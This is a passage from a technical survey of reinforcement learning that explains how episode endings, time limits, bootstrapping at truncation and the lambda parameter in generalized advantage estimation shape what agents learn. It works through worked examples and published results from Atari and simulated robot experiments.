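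The same positive reward did harm when the task required finishing quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. The agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. A third reward formula, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the untrained agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Agents then commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

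The remedy is to learn a reward for the ending as well. Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state to the end of every finished episode, the expert's and the agent's alike, and let the discriminator assign it a reward, r_end. The return from the last step then becomes

r + γr_end/(1 − γ)

instead of r alone. With this change the arm quickly learned both tasks from the human demonstrations. Putting the formula directly into the targets was much less stable in practice, so they let the critic learn the value of the absorbing state from stored transitions.

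*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) objects that a task can end in several ways, only some of them successful. All of these endings lead to the same absorbing state. At γ = 0.99, an r_end of 0.1 adds 9.9 to the return at every ending, successful or not, so only the rewards before the ending can make the returns differ.

The original mistake also persisted after Kostrikov and colleagues identified it. *LS-IQ* (2023) found that IQ-Learn, an imitation method published three years after their work, still assumed that absorbing states have zero value, and derived a corrected update. Some methods appear to work despite the assumption. *SQIL* (2019) sets the reward at the end of demonstrations to zero, and it worked both in tasks where ending means failure, such as walking without falling, and in tasks where it means success, such as landing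 on a target.

Testing an algorithm on only one type of task can hide the bias, because the bias raises the score when it matches the goal. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, therefore includes a pair in which the agent can move between two states until time runs out or leave early. All rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always prefers to survive, or always prefers to quit, does well on one and badly on the other.

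### Losing a life in Atari games

Many Atari games give the player several lives, and researchers disagree about whether losing one should count as termination. By the definition above it should not, because the game continues. But the deep Q-network (DQN), the 2015 system that brought deep reinforcement learning to these games, treated each lost life as the end of a training episode, and many later systems did the same.

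Suppose a player scores 1 point per step, γ is 0.99, and play resumes 10 steps after a lost life. If the end of the game is still far away, losing a life reduces the discounted return from 100 to about 90. Flagging the lost life as a termination reduces the return to 0, which exaggerates the loss about tenfold. But researchers judge agents by the undiscounted score. If the player could have survived another 500 steps on that life, losing it lowers the final score by roughly 500 points, because the number of lives is fixed. The flag misrepresents the game, but it can partly compensate for a discount factor that makes the end of the game too distant to matter.

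*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) compared the two treatments while reproducing DQN. In Breakout, the agent trained with the life-loss flag improved much faster. The agent trained without it reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more. In Seaquest, a more complex game with longer episodes, the flag gave clearly better scores throughout. Roderick and colleagues note that in games with positive rewards, the flag in effect trains the agent to avoid death above all else. They add that each "episode" now starts where the last life ended, so the starting states depend on how well the agent has been playing.

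In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of locked rooms and rare rewards, the flag severely hurt the performance of an agent with an exploration bonus. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reports an average score of 142.5 with the flag and 1,127 without it after 200 million frames. The paper presents this comparison as anecdotal, but the effect is plausible because dying in this game is very different from starting again, and a learner with the flag assigns no value to anything that follows a death.

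An agent that counts rewards after a death may choose to sacrifice a life. The Go-Explore agent in *First return, then explore* (2020) sacrificed lives in Montezuma's Revenge to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly. It often reached the final treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the simulator then kept it from advancing to the next level. The researchers ended its episodes at the first death to avoid the bug.

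Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommend using only the game-over signal for termination, not the loss of a life, partly because agents meant to be general should not depend on game-specific information. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) followed this advice in their software library, *Dopamine*, although the published versions of all four agents it reproduced had used life loss. In their own comparison, averaged over five runs, the choice could change reported scores dramatically, though less so for DQN. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) separates the termination flag from the reset, so the learner can receive a termination signal while the game continues. Based on tests on three games, it concludes that scores with and without this signal are not comparable.

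Even a game over is an ending only by convention, since the player can start again. Burda and colleagues removed the termination flag from their curiosity experiments and always bootstrapped across the restart, so death became an ordinary transition. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) also bootstraps across the restart for the curiosity reward, but treats a game over as termination for the game's own score. Otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, end the game on purpose and repeat this forever.

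## Time limits: part of the task or only part of training

A game over is part of the game, but many training episodes end only because a step counter reaches its limit. The software commonly resets simulated robots after 1,000 steps, even if they are walking well. What the designer wants the agent to do determines whether such a reset is a termination or a truncation, since the counter works the same way in both cases.

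Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. Sometimes the limit belongs to the task, as when a robot has to cover as much ground as possible in 300 steps. No reward can follow the limit, and the best action may depend on how much time is left, so the agent must observe the time left. Sometimes the task has no deadline, as when a robot should walk indefinitely, and the designer stops episodes only to give the agent experience from many starting points. Reward would have continued past the limit, so the target must include an estimate of it. (Designers face the same choice when a length cap cuts off a language model's response.)

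### A target for each case

Let T be the time limit and t the current step. For a task with a deadline, the one-step target is

r, if the episode ends for any reason, including the limit

r + γV(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise

The critic here takes the time left as an extra input. If the limit never varies, the number of steps elapsed works equally well. For a task without a deadline, the target is

r, if the task itself ends

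r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at the time limit

Pardo and colleagues call this rule partial-episode bootstrapping. The starting state's value target is the sum of discounted rewards up to the cutoff plus γᵀV(s_T), the critic's discounted value estimate for the state where the episode stopped.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step for as long as it keeps walking, and γ is 0.99. If the task has a deadline, the robot's position is worth 63.4 with 100 steps left, 9.6 with 10 steps left and 1 at the last step. If the task has no deadline, the same position is always worth 100. The bootstrapped target at a training cutoff is then 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the reset doesn't change the critic's estimate.

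Gymnasium's official guide, *Handling Time Limits*, makes the same distinction. If the time limit is part of the task, reaching it is a termination, and the agent's observations must include the time left. If the limit is imposed from outside, reaching it is a truncation, and the code should bootstrap. The guide also shows the usual mistake of multiplying the critic's estimate by (1 − done) instead of (1 − terminated). In older versions, the done flag covered both kinds of ending, so this code treats every time limit as the end of the task.

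### One state, conflicting targets

The mistake does most harm when the agent cannot observe the time. The walking robot looks the same at step 5 and at step 100, but its target is 1 + 0.99V at most steps and 1 at the cutoff. This is a form of state aliasing, in which situations that differ in value look identical to the learner. The critic can only learn an average of the conflicting targets.

If one visit in 100 falls on the cutoff, the critic's average value satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99V, which gives 50.3. This is wrong both for the task without a deadline, where the value is 100, and for the task with one, where the value falls from 63.4 to 1 over the episode. The unobserved limit acts like an extra 1% chance of ending at every step, which cuts the nominal horizon from 100 steps to about 50. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the critic would settle at 91.

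The average also depends on how the agent behaves. In an example by Pardo and colleagues, an agent that stays in its starting state for the whole episode reaches the time limit there once in every T visits, while an agent that always moves away never does. The apparent chance of an episode ending in that state therefore shifts during training, even though the task stays the same.

Bootstrapping adds another error. For the walking robot with γ = 1 and a real deadline of 100 steps, the number of rewards remaining, averaged over the episode, is 50.5. The one-step rule instead gives V = 1 + 0.99V, or V = 100, because 99 out of 100 updates add the value of the next state as if no time had passed. Monte Carlo targets avoid this error because they count only rewards received, so they would settle at 50.5. But this average is still wrong at almost every step, and in some tasks no policy based on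 it can succeed.

### The Last Moment problem

The Last Moment problem has two states. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every step, and the episode ends after T steps. An agent that observes the time left stays for T − 1 steps and jumps on the last step, for a total reward of 1.

An agent without the clock has to use the same probability of jumping, p, at every step in A. With T = 2, jumping at the first step earns 1 and then loses it, so the agent profits only if it stays and then jumps. The average return is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The conference paper states that the best policy without the clock is always to stay. A later revision by Pardo and colleagues corrects this for T = 2, where jumping half the time is best. For longer episodes, always staying is the best policy without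 the clock.

In the two-step version, suppose an agent learns Q values without seeing the clock, explores by choosing at random and uses γ = 1. It cannot tell the two steps apart, so it averages their targets. Two thirds of its visits to A come at the first step and one third at the second. The target for jumping is 0 at the first step, since the reward of 1 leads to a state worth −1, and 1 at the second, so the estimate settles at 1/3. The target for staying is the estimated value of A, 1/3, at the first step and 0 at the second, so that estimate settles at 2/9. The agent therefore jumps at once and earns nothing, even though staying at the first step is worth 1 and jumping is worth 0.

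Partial-episode bootstrapping produces a third policy. If the penalties in B continue past the cutoff, the trap has a value of −100 at γ = 0.99 and the agent never jumps. Never jumping is right if the task has no deadline, but if it has one, the agent gives up a guaranteed reward of 1.

### The Two-Goal Gridworld

Pardo and colleagues compare all three agents on a grid with a reward of 50 for reaching a goal in one corner and 20 for reaching a goal in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying put gives 0. Episodes start in random cells and end at a goal or after three steps. The agents learn Q values in a table with γ = 0.99.

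The standard agent does not observe the time and treats the limit as termination. A cell beside the larger goal gets the correct value of 49, because the move into the goal ends the episode whether or not time remains. In any cell farther away, the agent has one, two or three steps left when it moves, so a third of its moves run into the limit and only two thirds bootstrap. The value of such a cell is

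v(s) = ⅔(−1 + 0.99 · v(s′)) + ⅓(−1)

where s′ is the best neighbouring cell. This simplifies to −1 + 0.66v(s′). The limit has turned a discount factor of 0.99 into 0.66 and a nominal horizon of 100 steps into about three. Leaving the smaller goal aside, the values learned at each distance from the larger one are as follows.

| Moves from the 50 goal | Standard agent | Time-aware agent, 3 steps left | Bootstrapping agent |
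|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0 | 43.1 |

The time-aware agent learns a separate table for each number of steps left. It goes to the closest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays where it is. The bootstrapping agent always heads for the 50 goal, even from a cell beside the smaller goal, which is worth only 19 from there. The time-aware policy is optimal for a three-step task, and the bootstrapping policy is optimal for a task without a limit.

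The standard agent always heads for the closest goal, which is not optimal with or without the time limit. Four moves from the larger goal, it still expects a return of 12, although it cannot get there in three steps, so it makes three useless moves and loses 3 in reward. The estimate is too high because it includes value propagated back from cells that are out of reach. In the task without a limit, the same value table puts too low a value on distant rewards, so the agent takes 20 when 50 is available a few moves farther on.

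### Agents that observe the clock

Another small task, Queue of Cars, shows how the time left can change a policy gradually. The agent drives behind slow traffic, nine slots from an exit. Staying in the queue advances the car with 50% probability at each step. Overtaking advances it with 80% probability but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1. With unlimited time, the agent should never overtake. With a limit of 15 steps, which Pardo and colleagues used in an early version of the experiment, always staying in the queue succeeds 30% of the time and always overtaking succeeds 35% of the time. The better policy is to overtake only when time is running short for the remaining distance. PPO learned this policy when it received the time left as an input. Without that input, it learned fixed mixtures of the two actions that depended only on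 the car's position and varied between training runs.

Pardo and colleagues then ran PPO on 19 simulated robot tasks, with and without the time left as an input, given as a single number scaled from −1 to 1. (The later revision of their paper describes 9 tasks.) Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, except in one arm-reaching task with a limit of 50. With γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed similarly at first, but then the version without the time input stopped improving. As agents get better at staying upright, more of their episodes reach the limit, so the conflicting targets become more common. With γ = 1, the version without the time input often got drastically worse during training.

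γ matters here because it determines how much the true value changes over an episode. In the pendulum task, the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the true value stays within 5% of 100 until about 300 steps before the end, so a constant estimate is nearly right for most of the episode. At γ = 1, the true value falls in a straight line from 1,000 to 0, and no constant fits it for long. The critics that observed the time learned both curves, while those that did not learned a constant.

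Observing the clock also changed what the robots did. In a 300-step version of Hopper, the one-legged robot hopped forward efficiently, then dived forward just before the time limit. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The dive gains distance, and the robot would fall only after the limit, when rewards no longer count. The agent's horizon is the number of steps left, so it shrinks as the episode proceeds. Agents without the clock never learned the dive, and with γ = 1 they learned to stand still and collect the small reward for staying upright.

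Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons why many agents still do well without observing the time left. The limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, as in Atari games with a five-minute cap. The observations may contain clues to the time, such as the distance covered. The agent may seldom meet the same state with different amounts of time left, or a low γ may hide the conflict. A network with memory can also partly infer the time.

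### Training on short episodes for a task without end

A robot that has learned to dive at step 300 is useless for a task in which it must keep moving. Training without a time limit would remove the incentive to dive, but it would also remove the variety that comes from frequent restarts. Pardo and colleagues therefore kept training episodes short and changed only the advantage estimate, bootstrapping from the last state when an episode stopped without a fall. They used PPO with γ = 0.99 on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, with a limit of 300 steps per training episode and up to a million per test episode. The agents trained with this bootstrapping significantly outperformed standard PPO. For comparison, Pardo and colleagues also trained standard PPO with the usual limit of 1,000 steps.

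The best-known result concerns Hopper. According to the paper's introduction, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. The experiment section gives the training limit as 300 steps. The 200-step figure probably comes from a workshop version of the paper (Pardo et al., 2017), which reported the experiment with that limit. Across 40 training runs, the bootstrapping agent reached the million-step test limit 7 times, while standard PPO never lasted longer than 7,238 steps. At most 7 of the 40 runs can therefore have produced an agent that hopped for a million steps, so this result was an exception even with bootstrapping.

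With either training limit, the agent kept going for thousands of times longer than any episode it had experienced. It could do this without looking a million steps ahead, because hopping is a cycle, and an agent that ends every hop in a position from which it can hop again will continue indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has 0.004% of the weight of an immediate one. The result is therefore strong evidence that the policy was stable, but only weak evidence of how far ahead it looked. Bootstrapping changed how training accounted for consequences after the cutoff. The critic assigns a high value to a robot that is upright at step 300 and a low value to one that is falling, so the agent no longer gains by diving.

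Pardo and colleagues tested the same point on a less repetitive task, in which a ball pushes a cube to a marked position. Each success earns a reward of 1 and moves the mark, and the task never ends. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, so the reward for a second target mostly lay beyond the limit. In tests of 1,000 steps, the bootstrapping agent did far better than standard PPO. In the workshop experiments, its best test episode reached 36 targets, against 21 for standard PPO, whose scores also fell sharply after an early peak.

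### Old time-outs in a replay buffer

The shifting average causes further trouble for algorithms that train repeatedly on past experience stored in a replay buffer. Where time-outs happen depends on how the agent behaved when it collected the data, so a stored time-out reflects a policy the agent no longer follows.

Pardo and colleagues tested bootstrapping at time limits on a gridworld that Zhang and Sutton had used in 2017 to show that large replay buffers can slow learning badly. Each step gives a reward of -1, and an episode stops at the goal or after 200 steps. When the learner treated time-outs as terminations, performance deteriorated quickly as the buffer grew, as in the earlier study. When it bootstrapped at the time limit instead, it learned much faster, and buffer size had almost no effect. These results are averages over 30 runs.

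Time-outs recorded as terminations are especially harmful here because every step is penalized, so the agent tries to end the episode as quickly as possible. A time-out in the middle of the grid gets a target of −1, the same as the final step into the goal, so an ordinary cell is stored as terminal. Early in training the agent wanders and times out all over the grid, and a large replay buffer keeps these false terminations in the training data long after the agent has learned to avoid timing out.

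### Tests on other robots and algorithms

Later work on simulated robots mostly supports the correction, though not every comparison has found a benefit. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested it with TD3, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, and averaged ten runs per task. The correction improved scores significantly, most of all for the four-legged Ant and for HalfCheetah, two robots that reach the time limit more readily. The explanation predicts this pattern, since the time limit can't be mistaken for a real ending when a robot falls before reaching it.

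Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of copies of a four-legged robot at once, with a time-out that reset each robot after 20 seconds. The critic could learn to predict falls but not time-outs, because its inputs did not include the time. The robots learned to walk without bootstrapping at the time-outs, but adding it raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground and greatly reduced the critic's error.

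### How short episodes join into a long horizon

The pay-now example shows how a critic can connect a payment to a reward that never occurs in the same episode. Suppose the agent can pay 1 now to receive 2 after 60 steps, with γ = 0.99. Paying is worth −1 + 2 × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.09, so the agent should pay. But training stops every episode after 50 steps, before the reward arrives.

Some episodes start partway through the wait, for instance with 20 steps to go, and so include the reward. From these episodes, the critic learns that the state with the payment made and 10 steps to go is worth 2 × 0.99¹⁰ = 1.81. An episode that starts with the payment stops in this state. Its target is therefore −1 + 0.99⁵⁰ × 1.81, which is again 0.09, and the update makes paying more likely.

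With a longer delay, value passes back through several episodes, as it did along the row of three squares. Each episode samples at most 50 steps, but an action's estimated value can reflect consequences hundreds of steps away. Pardo and colleagues point out that bootstrapping works for any artificial ending. A designer can even stop an episode as soon as the agent enters a well-known state and use the critic's estimate in place of the remaining rewards.

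Researchers call this joining of separate experiences stitching. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) describes a maze experiment in which the training trajectories crossed at most four cells, but the tests included routes across the whole maze. A model trained to predict future states by the Monte Carlo method, which does not bootstrap, reproduced the short trajectories accurately but did not connect them, because its targets contained nothing from beyond the end of each trajectory.

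In the pay-now example, bootstrapping can stitch two episodes together because one stops in a state that the other visited. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) objects to the usual account of bootstrapping because trajectories rarely cross outside small tabular problems. A robot, for example, almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed. Value can then pass from one trajectory to another only if the critic assigns similar values to similar states. The paper also found that larger networks stitch much better. On this view, an agent's horizon depends partly on how well its network generalizes, so it can't be worked out from γ and the time limit alone.

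Generalization may also extend an agent's effective horizon. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies when agents that receive a goal as input can carry over success on nearby goals to distant ones. The paper proves that policies with this property exist and finds that some algorithms achieve it in practice. A policy can therefore act effectively over horizons longer than its training episodes.

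### When the critic cannot fill the gap

Partial-episode bootstrapping works only as well as the critic's estimate at the cutoff, and that estimate matters more when episodes are shorter. With 300-step episodes, 95 of the walking robot's starting value of 100 comes from observed rewards and 5 from the critic. With 50-step episodes, 39.5 comes from observed rewards and 60.5 from the critic. With episodes this short, an error of 10 in the estimate at the cutoff changes the starting value by 6, and it changes the values of states nearer the cutoff by almost the full 10.

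The estimate is least reliable for states that appear only at the cutoff. If every pay-now episode begins with the offer, the state with 10 steps to go occurs only as the last state of an episode. No recorded step starts from it, so the critic never gets a target for it. A critic that stores values in a table keeps the initial value for that state, usually 0, so the target for paying is −1, the same as if the code had treated the cutoff as the end of the task. A neural network outputs whatever it extrapolates from other states, which may be too high or too low. The bootstrapping code is correct in both cases, but the agent has no data on what happens after the limit.

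Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states widely enough for the agent to explore what lies beyond a short episode. Results from Reda and colleagues suggest how poorly an agent can perform without that variation. They trained Walker2D, their version of the two-legged robot, from nearly identical starting poses. The policy scored about 2,460 from its usual start but 10 from random poses, where a policy trained on random poses scored 585. HalfCheetah's narrowly trained policy did no worse from random poses than one trained on them, probably because HalfCheetah settles into similar positions however it starts. These scores measure policies, not critics, but a critic trained on the same narrow data has no better basis for judging unfamiliar states.

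Similar limits apply when a critic evaluates a finished policy from recordings. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) examines robot-arm recordings in which some attempts ran out of time. By default, its method gives a timed-out attempt the worst possible value. In theory, bootstrapping improves on this only if the attempt passes through a state that leads to one seen in a successful recording. The method scored best on the paper's measure for successes and worst on its measure for failures. The paper attributes both results to bootstrapping, which raises the estimated value of unfinished attempts that were on course, but also that of some failures.

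An estimate can also go out of date. PPO uses the critic's value for a timed-out state almost immediately and then discards the data, so an approximate value does little harm. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored steps many times. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) explain that SAC should not store this value, because the critic keeps changing and so does the policy whose next action the value assumes. Their code stores the state from just before the reset and recomputes its value at every update. It has to save this state deliberately because the simulator by default returns the first state of the next episode, and bootstrapping from that state would link two unrelated situations. With this change and several others, SAC matched PPO on seven walking robots. They tested the changes together, so it is unclear how much the treatment of time-outs contributed.

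Even a correct and current value estimate may not be enough if too little observed reward precedes it. Rudin and colleagues trained robots in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, but PPO updated the policy after every 24 steps and used the critic to estimate later rewards. Learning suffered when they made these stretches much shorter, even though the time limit and its treatment stayed the same. They attribute this to the advantage estimate, which needs rewards from several consecutive steps to work well.

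## Advantage estimation: how much of the future is observed and how much is guessed

An action gets credit only for the consequences included in its advantage estimate. In generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual choice in PPO, a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much of that estimate comes from observed rewards and how much from the critic.

### From one-step errors to GAE

Let δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) be the one-step error. Adding the next error, discounted once, gives

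δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ)

The two terms with V(sₜ₊₁) cancel, which leaves the two-step target minus the critic's estimate for the current state. In the same way, *k* errors add up to the *k*-step target minus V(sₜ). Schulman and colleagues average all these estimates with weights (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on, which sum to 1. The error at delay *l* appears in every estimate longer than *l* steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. The average is therefore

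Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the first error remains. At λ = 1, the later value estimates cancel, leaving the observed discounted return minus V(sₜ).

The weights shrink by a factor of γλ per step and sum to 1/(1 − γλ), so the usual convention puts the window of sampled evidence at that many steps. With γ = 0.99, the window is about 17 steps at λ = 0.95 and 9 steps at λ = 0.9, while the discount factor alone would give 100. The edge is as soft as the discount factor's: at λ = 0.95, 35% of the weight lies beyond step 17. (In a language model's response of several thousand tokens, 17 steps is a sentence or less.)

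The objective gives a reward *l* steps away a weight of γˡ. In the GAE estimate, the observed reward has a weight of γˡλˡ. The remaining γˡ(1 − λˡ) comes through the critic's value estimates for the states in between, which should each include that reward. At λ = 0.95, the observed share, λˡ, is 60% for a reward 10 steps away, 8% at 50 steps and 0.6% at 100 steps. The other 92% of the weight on a reward 50 steps away contributes only if the critic has learned to predict that reward.

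### What λ changes

If the critic is exact, V(sₜ₊₁) already reflects everything the action changed, and so does the first error. Later errors then average zero and add only noise from later actions and transitions. Lowering λ reduces this noise without changing the objective. Schulman and colleagues point out that a λ below 1 biases the estimate only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas a γ below 1 biases it relative to the undiscounted return, however accurate the critic is. They suggest that this is why the best λ in their experiments was much lower than the best γ, although λ = 0 was too biased to work well.

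Lowering λ greatly reduces noise. If each reward has independent noise with variance σ² and the critic is fixed, the variance of the estimate is about 50σ² at λ = 1, 8.7σ² at λ = 0.95 and σ² at λ = 0. However, the critic must then capture every dependency that extends beyond the window, and early in training it cannot capture any.

### The pay-now example with an untrained critic

Suppose the agent can accept an offer that gives a reward of −1 now and 2 after 50 steps, with γ = 0.99. Accepting is worth −1 + 2 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.21, so the agent should accept. The critic stores a separate value for each step of the wait, and all its values start at 0. After each episode in which the agent accepts, the critic replaces each of the waiting-step values with the old value plus the advantage estimate for that step. To keep the arithmetic simple, the critic's value for the state where the offer is made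 stays at 0, so the advantage estimate for declining is always 0.

The first time the agent pays, only two errors are nonzero: −1 at the payment and +2 fifty steps later. The estimate for paying is therefore −1 + 2(γλ)⁵⁰. Repeating the calculation with the updated critic gives these estimates.

| Time the agent pays | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −1.00 | −0.91 | 0.21 |
| 2nd | −1.00 | −0.66 | 0.21 |
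| 3rd | −1.00 | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| 4th | −1.00 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| 5th | −1.00 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 10th | −1.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 51st | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

At λ = 0, value moves back one step per episode, as it did in the row of three squares. It reaches the state just after the offer at the 50th payment, and the estimate is right at the 51st. At λ = 0.95, the first payment gives every state in the wait some value, from 2 at the last step down to 0.1 at the first, and each later payment builds on these values. The estimate turns positive at the fifth payment, or at the eighth if λ = 0.9.

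The agent may stop paying before the credit arrives. The two-action policy from the first section starts with a 50% chance of paying and has a step size of 1. At λ = 0.95, the chance of paying falls to 24% over the first four payments and then recovers. At λ = 0, it falls to 2.5% after five payments, and the credit takes another 45 to arrive. An agent could therefore fail to learn a 50-step dependency that its objective counts and its critic could represent, because it stopped collecting the evidence. A network that generalizes across the wait would need fewer payments than this table of separate values, and one with a small step size would need more.

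### Three boundaries in a rollout buffer

PPO does not wait for episodes to end. It runs many copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps (24 for the walking robots of Rudin and colleagues) and stores the results in a rollout buffer. One row of the buffer can hold parts of several episodes, and its last step often falls in the middle of one. The code works backwards from that last step with the recurrence

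Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁

which produces the same weighted sum as before. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, describes a library that computes GAE and six related quantities on graphics processors, and specifies what has to change at each kind of boundary. The last column below applies the rules to the earlier one-step example, with a reward of 1, state values of 5 and 6, and γ = 0.9. It adds λ = 0.95 and an advantage estimate of 2 at the following step.

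| Step | Advantage estimate Âₜ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) + γλÂₜ₊₁ | 3.11 |
| Termination | rₜ − V(sₜ) | −4 |
| Truncation | rₜ + γV(final state) − V(sₜ) | 1.4 |
| End of the fragment | rₜ + γV(next state) − V(sₜ) | 1.4 |

Termination and truncation both cut the link to Âₜ₊₁, because the next entry in the row belongs to a different episode. Only termination also sets the future value to zero. At a truncation, the code needs the value of the state in which the episode stopped. If it mistakenly uses the first state of the next episode, and that state has a value of 2, the 1.4 becomes −2.2.

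The formula treats the end of the fragment like a truncation, although no episode has ended there. The next state lies outside the buffer, so the code has to evaluate it separately. Its value enters the last one-step error, and the recurrence starts from an advantage of 0 because there are no later rewards to compare with the critic's estimate.

Starting the recurrence from the critic's value instead is an easy mistake, because code for discounted returns does this, but in GAE it counts the same future twice. The estimate in the example becomes 1.4 + 0.855 × 6 = 6.53, and the error spreads back through every earlier step of the unfinished episode. Zehnder warns that such mistakes produce finite, plausible numbers, so a test that checks only for invalid values will miss them. The library therefore compares every routine with a separate step-by-step implementation.

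Fragments also limit how many observed rewards an estimate can use. The last action in a fragment gets a one-step estimate whatever λ is, and no action in a 24-step fragment gets more than 24 observed rewards. In the pay-now example, if the first of these fragments begins at the offer, the estimate for paying is −1 the first two times, even at λ = 1. It rises to 0.21 only the third time, after the reward has propagated back through two fragments via the critic's value estimates. Setting λ = 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent learns from complete returns.

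### A hidden state the critic cannot account for

In the examples so far, the state recorded the payment. If it does not, the critic assigns the same values to the wait whether the agent paid or declined, so these values cancel when we compare the two actions. The difference between the two estimates then remains −1 + 2(γλ)⁵⁰ however long training lasts. It is −0.91 at λ = 0.95 and becomes positive only for λ above 0.996, which corresponds to a window of about 73 steps.

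In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) calculates how much harm a hidden state does in a small control problem. The agent observes one number, *v*, and pushes on it 20 times per unit of time to hold it near zero. It cannot see a second number, *z*, that also pushes on *v*. The correlation time of *z*, roughly how long a random push lasts before it fades, is one unit of time, or 20 steps. The policy pushes back with a force of *k* times *v*, and learning adjusts *k*. The penalty is *v*² plus the square of the force.

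The best policy of this form has *k* = 1.65. Its cost is 10.4% higher than that of the best possible controller, which estimates *z* from past observations, so the agent's limited view makes the best policy available to it only slightly worse. When the agent learns from one-step estimates, the average update reaches zero only at *k* = 24.8, where the cost is 35% above that of the best available policy. In all six runs that started at the best available policy, the agent moved away from it.

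The critic causes this even though its formula can represent the true values exactly. On average, *z* pushes *v* away from zero as fast as the agent pushes it back, so *v* stays away from zero. Because the critic has no term for *z*, it attributes this persistence to *v* itself. The value function it learns curves 15 times too sharply and greatly exaggerates how much return is lost when *v* is large, so the policy learns to push too hard. With a critic that also observes *z*, the update settles at *k* = 1.65.

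A longer window removes the problem, but the change is abrupt. The table converts λ into a window length in correlation times and gives the cost at the point where the average update is zero.

| λ | Window, in correlation times | Cost above the best available policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 14 | 0.1% |

Gözel repeated the calculation for hidden states with different correlation times and for agents that act more or less often. The excess cost fell to half its initial level once the window reached 1.9 to 3.4 correlation times, depending on the case. A λ that is safe in one environment can therefore be harmful in another. At λ = 0.97, the excess is 29.6% in the original problem and 3.9% when the hidden state fades twice as fast.

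The formula for the average update at each λ is proved for this model. The rule about 1.9 to 3.4 correlation times is a numerical pattern, which Gözel calls a heuristic. There is also no proof that an actual run, with its noisy updates, converges to the point where the average update is zero.

To test whether the pattern holds for neural networks, Gözel trained PPO on the same problem for ten million steps, with five runs per setting. One group of agents saw only the current value of *v*, and the other saw the last 32 values, which cover 1.6 correlation times and contain information about *z*. At λ = 0.9, the median cost was 0.318 without the past values and 0.317 with them. At λ = 0.99, it was 0.234 without them and 0.227 with them. The best available policy without memory has a cost of 0.220, so raising λ removed most of the excess over that policy, while access to past observations made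 almost no difference. The costs at λ = 0.9 were also higher than the calculated 0.292, which the theory does not explain.

With exploration noise held fixed, all five agents at λ = 0.9 left the good policy, while four of five at λ = 0.99 stayed near it. This contradicts Gözel's prediction that the failures at λ = 0.9 came from exploration noise dying out late in training. The finding about memory is less secure. In an earlier implementation with shorter training, agents that saw past values did reach the best available policy at λ = 0.9, and Gözel has not found out why the results differ. The experiments also cover only one family of environments and one algorithm, and they don't include recurrent networks.

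### Longer targets when learning from a fixed log

With fresh data from the current policy, the main drawback of a longer window is noise. For an offline agent, which learns from a fixed log, a longer window also makes the targets depend more on the actions of whoever produced the log, and those may be worse than the actions the agent would take.

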